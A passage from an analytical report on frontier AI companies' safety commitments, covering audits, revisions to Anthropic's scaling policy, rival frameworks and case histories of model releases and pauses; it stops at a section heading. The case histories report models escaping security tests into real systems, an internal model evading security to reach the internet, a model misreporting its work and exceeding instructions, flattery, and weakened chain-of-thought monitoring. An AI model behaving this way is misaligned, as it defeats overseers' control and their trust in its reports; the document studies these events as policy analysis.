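Jurkovic and colleagues described their 2026 review as relatively lightweight. They relied solely on Anthropic's report, whereas the reviewers for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) also interviewed staff and received written answers to questions. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the 2026 review but removed nothing. It deserves credit for allowing such a critical review to be published, although the public might never learn of a review that a company vetoed.

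METR had more access for its next two publications. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, this time from models that automate AI research. But it thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. This review came closer to checking a promise than the public audits do, because METR compared private evidence with a threshold Anthropic had set for itself.

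The public could see much less of that evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that important evidence was missing. Competition thus gave Anthropic a reason to withhold evidence from the public even in an audit it had welcomed, and readers have to trust METR's judgement of what they can't see.

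In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) doubts that METR is independent enough to audit Anthropic. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. He also considers METR too small for the job and points out that Anthropic can revoke METR's access.

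METR's friendly relationship with Anthropic evidently hasn't prevented it from criticizing the company. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's previous risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and then reviewed the changes Anthropic planned to make. But METR still depends on Anthropic for access, and an evaluator that expects to need access next year has a reason to be cautious in its criticism.

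Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that accountants check figures against settled rules, but AI companies don't yet make standardised claims about risk that even a more independent auditor could clearly confirm or refute. Cotra argues that safety standards can't develop while everyone has to rely on judgements they can't inspect.

### Whether commercial pressure makes a difference

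None of these audits compares companies under stronger and weaker commercial pressure. The audit with the widest private access, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all compete to build the best models.

The rankings are a poor substitute for such a comparison. OpenAI and Anthropic, which depend heavily on selling AI models, scored highest on the White House commitments, while Apple, which earns most of its money from devices, scored lowest. This is probably because frontier companies have larger safety teams and more to publish, and because the original commitments were aimed at models beyond the existing frontier. It's also possible, but less likely, that pressure makes companies keep their promises.

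All 16 companies promised to report both what their models can do and how they tested them for safety. Wang and colleagues found that every company had described its model's capabilities, which also helps to sell the product, but only five had reported safety evaluations. Differences between companies can't explain this gap, because the same 16 companies made both promises. Part of the reason may be that safety testing takes more work than describing a product. But Microsoft, which presumably had the resources for that work and met 73% of the indicators overall, was among the eleven that got no credit for reporting safety evaluations.

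## How the written safety policies have changed

Auditors score a safety policy as it stands on one date, but the company can rewrite it at any time. Comparing the versions shows which obligations the company added or dropped, and when. It can't show how the company behaved, because a change in the text only shows what the company wants to be free to do. For example, Anthropic could drop a promise to pause and then pause anyway, or keep the promise and decide that no model had met the conditions for pausing.

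Changes to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) are the easiest to trace. It was the first safety framework, it has had nine versions, and Anthropic logs the changes. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that many other companies modelled their frameworks on the RSP, and that these frameworks then became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

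### The promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, matched levels of model capability with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Anthropic would pause if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

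The promise was weaker than it sounded, because the policy contained an escape clause. In 2023 the clause covered only an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Williams and Freund found that Anthropic widened it in the second version of the policy, of October 2024. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. It would then press the US government to regulate. In principle, every safeguard in the policy now depended on what rivals did. Many readers still thought the promise was binding, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them.

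Anthropic also relaxed some smaller rules. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. In May 2025 it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that its ASL-3 security had to withstand. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model, and that outsiders were more likely to misuse one by using prompts that bypass its safeguards. Both explanations are plausible, but Anthropic loosened each rule around the time it began to matter, and it did not need outside approval to do so.

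### What version 3.0 removed and added

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and was a complete rewrite.

| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | No training or release of potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards, subject to the escape clause | Delay required only in two situations that depend on rivals |
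| Existing ASL-3 safeguards | Required | Required, whatever rivals do |
| Security against weight theft by states | Required at a higher capability level | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Models that automate AI research | A written case that Anthropic has reduced the risks to an acceptable level | Safety goals and a risk report; the written case becomes an industry recommendation |
| Plans for future safeguards | Broad standards, partly undefined | A public roadmap with dated goals |

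Anthropic therefore kept its existing protections but dropped its promises about stronger ones. It replaced those promises with the roadmap and the risk reports.

The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic calls them "not hard commitments" but promises to grade its progress publicly. By April it had met two of them, neither very demanding. It had launched research projects on unconventional ways to protect its models and finished an internal report on data retention. A third goal was harder, and Anthropic had only moderate confidence of meeting it. It wanted an internal method for bypassing its chemical and biological weapons filters that worked at least as well as the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met this goal on 6 October, almost three months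 early.

Anthropic has to publish a risk report every three to six months explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. It must acknowledge a significant risk even if rivals' models already pose a similar one. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve the report. If the decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals create much of the risk anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it too.

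Anthropic's policy requires outside review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model, a term with a strict definition, and the public version omits information a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they can publish criticism as long as they protect confidential information. Anthropic had not judged any model highly capable when METR reviewed its August report, so this rule didn't require that review.

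Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, includes changes that both strengthen and weaken its safeguards. Since April the trust has been able to request an outside review, and it must approve the reviewers. But Anthropic now guarantees the full risk report to only 200 employees, whereas version 3.0 promised it to all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of some information. This weakens a safeguard because Anthropic relies on employees who have read the full report to object if the public version omits too much.

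### When rivals' behaviour obliges Anthropic to wait

An appendix to version 3.0 sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations. The conditions are the same in version 3.4.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay development and release as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
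| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it can |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

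Suppose that Anthropic and two rivals all have highly capable models, and one rival is careless. The appendix doesn't require Anthropic to wait, because Anthropic isn't clearly ahead and its competitors aren't all careful. This is probably the most likely case, given how closely the frontier companies compete, and it is also when a promise to wait would matter most.

The promise may add little when Anthropic has a clear lead. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, the leader chooses the highest level of safety that keeps it ahead, even though it has made no promise.

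The conditions also require evidence Anthropic may be unable to get. The company acknowledges that it will often have too little information about competitors and will have to use its judgement. If the evidence isn't clear or strong enough, the obligation to delay doesn't apply.

In version 3.1 (April 2026), Anthropic added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other situations too. This reserves the freedom to pause, which Anthropic says it already had.

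### A threshold that proved hard to measure

The two promises to delay and the rule on outside review all depend on the definition of a highly capable model. Anthropic has revised that definition twice since February.

Before version 3.0, Anthropic had a lower threshold for AI that automates AI research, which a model reached if it could do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that being confident about this was becoming harder and the assessments were more subjective than the company would like. Two weeks later, it dropped this threshold and kept only a higher one, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one year.

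Under version 3.4, a model crosses the remaining threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also crosses the threshold if Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities improving at twice the normal rate, with automation as a plausible main cause and further acceleration likely. The normal rate is either the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect or the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI, whichever is faster.

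Doubling the rate of progress is a demanding test. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year, their combined effect grows ninefold. Twice that rate means two years of progress in one, or 9 × 9 = 81-fold growth. Under the July revision, Anthropic also will not count the threshold as crossed if AI makes research much faster but something else keeps overall progress from speeding up, though an ordinary reader might count that case. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

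Another reason Anthropic rewrote the policy, according to Williams and Freund, is that the old version gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold. Such a declaration could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Version 3.0 makes the consequences milder, which weakens this incentive but doesn't remove it, since crossing the threshold could still bring a compulsory review and, in some situations, a delay.

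Anthropic may soon have to decide. According to IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news site, the company told investors in early November that it might soon reach the threshold, based on internal measurements and expectations for its next models. It also admitted that it had once failed to notice a large acceleration in its research as it happened, and said it was considering another revision of the policy to keep humans in control of frontier development. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that METR published a finding the same month that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, though how close this is to a doubling depends on the rate used for comparison.

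Measurement difficulty is a good reason to clarify a threshold while models are still well below it, but it would be a much less convincing reason to raise a threshold that a model had just reached.

### What the other companies wrote

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Under it, OpenAI rated each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical. It promised to release only models rated medium or below after safeguards, and to stop developing any that remained critical. In the April 2025 revision, OpenAI kept only the high and critical levels, and replaced the rating after safeguards with a judgement about whether the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. It also stopped tracking persuasion as one of the framework's main risks.

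The revision added a clause allowing OpenAI to adjust its own requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards would also have to remain more protective than the other developer's.

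OpenAI's clause resembles the one Anthropic had before 2026, which also started from a high standard and allowed the company to lower it if a rival was careless. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic now starts from a lower standard and raises it if rivals are careful or if it has a clear lead. If one company at the frontier is careless, either approach can lead to weaker safeguards. But OpenAI would have to announce that it was lowering its standard, whereas Anthropic would explain in a risk report why it had not raised its own.

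In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI announced rules that don't depend on what rivals do. They cover the period before release, when a company can race without the public noticing. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access and has a central system that can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. It also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

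Google DeepMind had made much the same point a year before Anthropic. In its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, it presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted them too. In September 2025 it added harmful manipulation to the risks it tracks and extended safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research.

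Under its first safety framework, published in February 2025, Meta would stop developing a model that reached the critical risk level. A model reached that level only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome, so a danger that another company's model already posed might not have counted. Meta has since published a more detailed framework.

xAI's framework of August 2025 has one of the few numerical limits. xAI would release a model only if it lied less than half the time on a test of honesty under pressure. Outsiders can check a promise like that, but a model could lie in 49% of cases and still pass.

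### The argument against pausing alone

Anthropic's main defence of version 3.0 is that the danger to the public comes from all frontier models together. If one company paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on without strong ones, the least careful developers would set the pace of development. The company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier and to benefit the public in other ways. The pause could therefore make the world less safe.

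Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, adds a practical argument, which Williams and Freund summarise. Building the ASL-3 protections took a great deal of effort, and Karnofsky claims that the strictest security standards can't be met at present. If so, a company that promised to meet those standards before continuing would in effect be promising to stop.

This is a serious argument, and in most economic models of a race, a company that slows down alone loses ground. But Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", and its escape clause already allowed it to lower its safeguards if that situation arose. Williams and Freund reply that relying on the clause would have encouraged Anthropic to argue that it was adding little risk, even when that wasn't true. Version 3.0 leaves much of this temptation in place, because Anthropic can still justify a decision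 partly by pointing to its rivals, but it has to write down the comparison and get the approval of its board and the trust.

Any company that thinks it is more careful than its rivals can also make this argument, and most probably think this. If they all keep going for that reason, none of them will pause.

The argument against pausing alone is also weaker for short pauses, because a company that stops for a few weeks is unlikely to lose its place at the frontier or its ability to do safety research. In Gan's model, even a drastic slowdown by one company reduced the risk somewhat, but the model's three companies are equally careful, so it leaves out the possibility that a reckless rival takes the lead. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to slow down too if one firm credibly commits to a slower pace, but Anthropic gave up its best-known commitment of that kind in February.

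If the real problem is coordination, then the remedy is regulation, and Williams and Freund thought Anthropic was doing less to promote strong rules than its own reasoning required. In November, Amodei partly answered this criticism by proposing legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators and limit the pace of development.

### Whether it was ever a commitment

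Critics reply that a promise that a company drops when it becomes hard to keep was never a commitment. Mowshowitz argued after the February rewrite that Anthropic had broken promises people had relied on, and had made it harder for companies and governments to trust each other's promises. Mowshowitz still credited the company for announcing the change openly instead of waiting to break the promise.

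Anthropic has kept at least one moderately difficult safety commitment, since it built the ASL-3 protections that its old policy called for and has kept them in place. But a company that keeps such a promise can still break one that is much harder to keep. The pause commitment was meant for those harder cases, since a company hardly needs a promise to do what is easy. No one can know whether Anthropic would have paused, though Williams and Freund already thought it unlikely.

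They worry more about what outsiders lose without the commitment. If Anthropic had released a model without adequate safeguards while the commitment was in force, it would have faced public scrutiny and perhaps government intervention. An actual pause would have been credible evidence that the company considered the danger serious. A risk report in which the company calls the risk unacceptable but defends the release anyway would probably get much less attention.

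Williams and Freund at first reacted badly to version 3.0 but came to see it more favourably, because they prefer honesty about limits to a promise that a company won't keep. That is a good defence of what Anthropic did in 2026, but a weaker one of the years before, when Anthropic benefited from a reputation for a firmer promise than it had made. Williams and Freund also suggest commitments that Anthropic could have made without waiting for rivals, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain capability. Neither would have exposed Anthropic to much of the competitive loss it feared, so the argument about pausing alone doesn't explain why it left them out.

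They also feared that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies. The *AI Safety Index* later criticised four companies, including Anthropic, for weaker pause commitments. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published their clauses about rivals in 2025, so Anthropic's rewrite can't have caused them.

### Embedded evaluators and the 14-day wait

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) promised in September that Anthropic would give outside evaluators, such as METR, continuing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety practices and kept its commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators had begun work by the end of November.

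Anthropic made this promise without waiting for its rivals, although Amodei wanted governments to require the same of them. Limits on the pace of development, however, were to come from coordination among companies in democratic countries and then with other governments. This difference is consistent with the February argument, since a company that lets evaluators in gives up some secrecy but loses little speed. Embedding evaluators at every frontier company could also help with the largest practical weakness of the appendix on rivals, because Anthropic could find out whether its competitors' safeguards were strong, and they could check Anthropic's. Evaluators at Anthropic alone would reassure only its competitors.

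In 2023, Amodei thought a pause made little sense because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could use the extra time from a pause to study those problems. Amodei now thinks that another year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

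On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would wait 14 days before using a new model to help build others, its first promise about the pace of development. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each model speeds up the development of its successor. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, and The Straits Times attributes the shorter wait to commercial pressure, including from investors. That interpretation is reasonable, but Anthropic didn't give this reason itself. Amodei argued that even a short wait prevents a new model from starting on its successor at once, and said that Anthropic might lengthen the wait.

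Outside criticism may also have influenced the decision. Twelve days earlier, the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) had attacked the company over the same process, though the timing alone can't show whether the statement had any effect.

The wait is easier to check than most of the RSP because it doesn't depend on a judgement about risk or on what rivals do. But Anthropic announced it in an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who described such measures as first steps that the company hopes to formalise. Until the company adds them to the RSP, the policy's record of changes and its procedure for staff to report violations don't cover them.

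The same essay contains an informal version of the old pause commitment. Amodei rejects a general halt to AI development, but writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. That condition is much harder to meet than the one in 2023, when Anthropic was supposed to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards for its next model.

### The White House Accord

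On 29 September 2026, President Trump and representatives of six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

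- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from breaking into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

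The accord adds little to what Anthropic had already promised. It matters more for xAI, whose framework was rated poorly by auditors, because it commits the company to external audits and board oversight. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. These meetings could eventually give each company better evidence about the others' safeguards. Anthropic's appendix requires such evidence before the company will match those safeguards.

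The accord creates no new legal requirements and has no penalties. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, similarly summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Han's case for voluntary commitments does not support the accord, because it depends on punishing companies that break their commitments. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Until then, the auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, and outsiders may learn of a failure only if the company chooses to disclose it.

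## Case histories of models released, withdrawn or held back

The White House Accord leaves each company to judge when a model is safe enough, so companies' past decisions are better evidence of how they will act than the text they signed. The useful facts about each decision are what the company knew, what it stood to gain, what it chose and what happened next. Most of these facts come from the companies themselves, so their admissions deserve more trust than their explanations.

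### GPT-4o and the testers OpenAI overruled

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to the account OpenAI published on 2 May, the update had done well in the usual tests, and the few users who received it in an A/B test, which compared it with the old version, had seemed to like it. But some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time.

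About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even a slightly more likeable version could increase use considerably. To please users, OpenAI had also added a training reward based on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It later concluded that this had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI had good figures for the update but also a vague unease about it, and chose to launch it.

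Within days it was clear that the model would endorse people's doubts, feed their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. It called the launch the wrong decision and promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if users in an A/B test liked the model.

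A short A/B test was a poor guide because it mostly measures first impressions, and Kirk and colleagues found that a warm model's initial appeal fades.

OpenAI could withdraw the update quickly partly because it had an earlier version ready and customers lost only an update they had used for a few days. Removing a model that people have grown used to is much harder. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users complained that it brought the old model back for paying subscribers within days.

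### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the late safety report

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and opened it to free users within days. The model immediately ranked first on LMArena, a leaderboard on which people compare the answers of anonymous models. Google did not publish a model card with the release, although it had promised the White House in 2023 to report on the safety of every significant new model. The company told TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that a card would follow when the model became generally available, but any registered user could already use it.

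Google published a short model card on 16 April and a fuller one on 28 April. In the fuller card, it disclosed that the model had passed an early-warning level for help with cyberattacks, though not the danger threshold. Google thought a later version might reach that threshold within months, and it had sped up its work on safeguards. Google may not have had this result on launch day, but for a month nobody outside the company could tell whether it had.

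In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was keeping them. The company seems to have faced little beyond criticism. Users were unlikely to notice that Gemini 2.5 Pro's safety report was missing, and Google took three weeks to publish even a short one, whereas OpenAI reversed its decision on GPT-4o in four days after a change that users could
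 see for themselves, the model's flattery.

### GPT-6 Astra and the order of events

OpenAI slowed Astra down before it had settled how dangerous the model was.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability, paused some work and slowed the model's development |
| 1 September | Confirmed the Critical rating and announced limits on the model's strongest cyber functions |
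| 3 September | Released the model to the public as GPT-6 Astra |
| 5 November | Launched GPT-6 Cyber, a version for security research |

*OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reported the August announcement on the day OpenAI made it. Acting on a suspicion was cautious, because a company that waits for proof may keep training a dangerous model. But it also meant that the confirmed rating came only two days before the release, which left outsiders no time to examine OpenAI's reasons or object to them. Senator Chris Van Hollen asked the company to reconsider the release and was still waiting for answers on 29 September, according to a post quoted in *OpenAI Scraps Rollout of New Model over Safety Concerns* (lamplighter, 2026) on the discussion site Drudge Retort.

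OpenAI released Astra, its most capable model, knowing a good deal about the danger and knowing that one way of monitoring it had become less reliable. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that in expert-led tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system, and built working attacks on them. It also reports that monitors became substantially less able to follow the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it acts. Monitors read that reasoning to catch a model planning something it shouldn't do.

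OpenAI also had a great deal to gain from releasing Astra, and few companies would willingly delay such a launch for long. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, describes a launch aimed at businesses that presented Astra as "the world's best computer use model", able to work across browsers, spreadsheets and desktop programs much as an employee does. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by welcoming reporters to the AGI era.

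OpenAI decided that several layers of protection together were enough. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists stricter isolation of the model, encryption of its saved training states and monitoring of how it uses tools. The first two mainly protect against theft or escape, while the third can also catch misuse. These layers mattered because the model's refusals were imperfect.

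OpenAI also split the release, giving only a limited group of testers the model's full power, as Fried reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (2026). The public version allowed only defensive cyber work, and OpenAI planned to open the advanced functions in stages through Daybreak, its programme for defenders, according to ITmedia NEWS's *OpenAI、「GPT-6 Astra」を一部組織向けに公開 サイバー能力が初の「Critical」に* (2026). Two months later, it launched GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model built to keep vulnerability research within its authorised scope, as Riley reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (2026). The new product was based on the same cyber skill that had delayed Astra in August.

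OpenAI insiders made the final decision to release GPT-6 Astra. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior management can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the result. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes alignment evaluations by two outside testers, AISI and Apollo Research, but neither could have stopped the launch. The framework probably made OpenAI slower and more careful, but it left the hardest judgement, whether the safeguards were good enough, to people with a strong interest in approving them.

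### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from most of its customers, the clearest case of a company holding back a finished and valuable model. The company knew how good the model was at breaking software and gave it only to selected organisations. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Fable 5 was more capable than any model Anthropic had previously made generally available. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, said the company now had more confidence in its guardrails.

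If that is the whole explanation, the limited release worked as it should, giving partners two months to repair their software while Anthropic improved its safeguards. But the timing also suited the business, because Anthropic had filed confidentially for its share listing earlier in June and it would have been awkward to approach investors with its best product still off the market. To separate the two motives, an outsider would need to know what standard the safeguards had to meet, and whether Anthropic set it in April or only once it wanted to sell.

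The Fable 5 guardrail that caused trouble concerned advanced AI development, not cyberattacks. Readers of Anthropic's 319-page safety document found that the guardrail silently passed some requests on this subject to a weaker model, so a researcher using Fable 5 to build an AI system could get worse help without knowing it.

Anthropic apologised and changed the rule the day after the release. Flagged requests would still go to a weaker model, Opus 4.8, but users would now see when this happened, and developers using the API would get a reason for a refusal.

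The restriction is weak evidence that Anthropic gave up anything for safety, because it also hindered competitors. Anthropic said it continued to downgrade some requests partly because its terms of service forbid customers from using its models to build competing AI systems, a rule it called standard in the industry. It also cited national security, giving the example of a foreign adversary using Claude to get more performance from its own chips.

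Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, proposed that the company with the best model should agree not to use it for frontier AI development, while everyone else should have access to it. The leader would then stop pulling further ahead. Anthropic would have given up much more by making this promise, because it used its strongest models heavily in its own work. The 14-day wait it announced in November is a small step toward Howard's proposal, since it restricts Anthropic's own use of a new model.

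### Model 2, unreleased but in use

In August, Anthropic disclosed a model it called Model 2, which appeared to be stronger than Mythos and had no planned release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that Anthropic described it as one of many exploratory versions it trains but does not intend to sell. Anthropic's staff used Model 2 and Mythos 5 heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data.

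Anthropic was less confident in its risk assessment of this model than it had been in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests of what a model can do no longer registered improvements. That uncertainty would be a good reason to hold the model back from the public, and an equally good reason for caution inside the company, where Anthropic was letting the model write code.

Anthropic probably gave up little by not releasing Model 2. The model was noticeably better at many internal tasks, but the improvement was smaller than from Opus 4.6 to Mythos, so customers would have gained less from it. Anthropic also kept the benefit that matters most in a race, faster development of the next model. One analyst told Axios that Anthropic would most likely reach AGI first if others slowed down and it did not pause internally.

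Model 2 shouldn't count as a case of restraint unless evidence appears that Anthropic wanted to release it. Keeping it in-house didn't protect the public from accidents or theft, and by Fudenberg and Koh's reasoning, it could also make rivals less willing to hold back.

### Training pauses after models got out of tests

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that models undergoing security tests had broken into or otherwise interfered with real outside systems, and both then paused some of their work. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward. Anthropic paused less of its training, but for longer. It stopped the higher-risk exercises for unreleased models for several weeks and also suspended outside cyber tests of them, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized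 actions*. Most of the training had resumed by the time the public heard about it at the start of September.

Anthropic had previously argued that it had no immediate need to pause as long as it followed its safety rules. The incidents changed its behaviour, if not its general position. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams stopped developing new features. Each team had to meet set security criteria before its members could return to their old jobs. This is more convincing than a pause of fixed length, because it lasts until the work is done. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) dates the first of these transfers to April, before the incidents became public, so the incidents can't explain all of them.

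The companies used the time to build ways to stop a model quickly. OpenAI's new monitors alert staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity and pause the model if nobody resolves the alert in that time. Anthropic's system blocks an action that looks like an escape from a test and ends the task.

Both companies were preparing to go public, and Nolan describes them as competing to appear more attentive to safety without slowing so much that customers left for a better model. A partial pause in training fits both aims. Customers keep the models they already use, and the company can make up some of the lost time later. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, called the changes a good first step but wanted predictable pacing that outsiders could verify.

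OpenAI soon paused again, and from 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. An internal model had got around security measures to reach the internet without permission, as Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026).

### The cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

During that second pause, OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). The decision cost OpenAI more than an ordinary delay would have.

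OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October but cancelled the release over safety concerns, according to Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*. The model wrote better than its predecessors and could finish more difficult tasks without help. But OpenAI's researchers found that it was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to exceed its instructions, continuing without permission and sometimes using outside tools that might be unsafe.

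OpenAI's reasons for the cancellation match what it promised after the GPT-4o episode. In 2025 it launched an update that users liked, despite its testers' doubts, and then promised to let problems such as deception block a launch. Seventeen months later it cancelled a more capable model, partly because the model was deceptive. OpenAI had made the promise before it knew which model it would have to give up, and its internal plans had included releasing this one within days or weeks. The cancellation is therefore one of the better candidates for a case in which a company kept its commitment.

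There are other explanations, though. An agent that misreports its work and ignores its limits is a bad product, and business customers would have found out quickly. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than four weeks, so OpenAI still had a new model to sell. OpenAI was also under scrutiny. The post by lamplighter quotes a BBC report that June incidents involving its models had become public only the week before.

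Academics who commented on the decision mostly welcomed it but worried about who had made it. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford argued that such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it odd to debate the matter at all, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. Baronchelli also noted that OpenAI had not released enough information to judge how likely this model was to cause harm. The public therefore can't tell whether the model was bad enough to fail an ordinary standard or only slightly flawed and held to a strict one.

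### What Anthropic delayed in November

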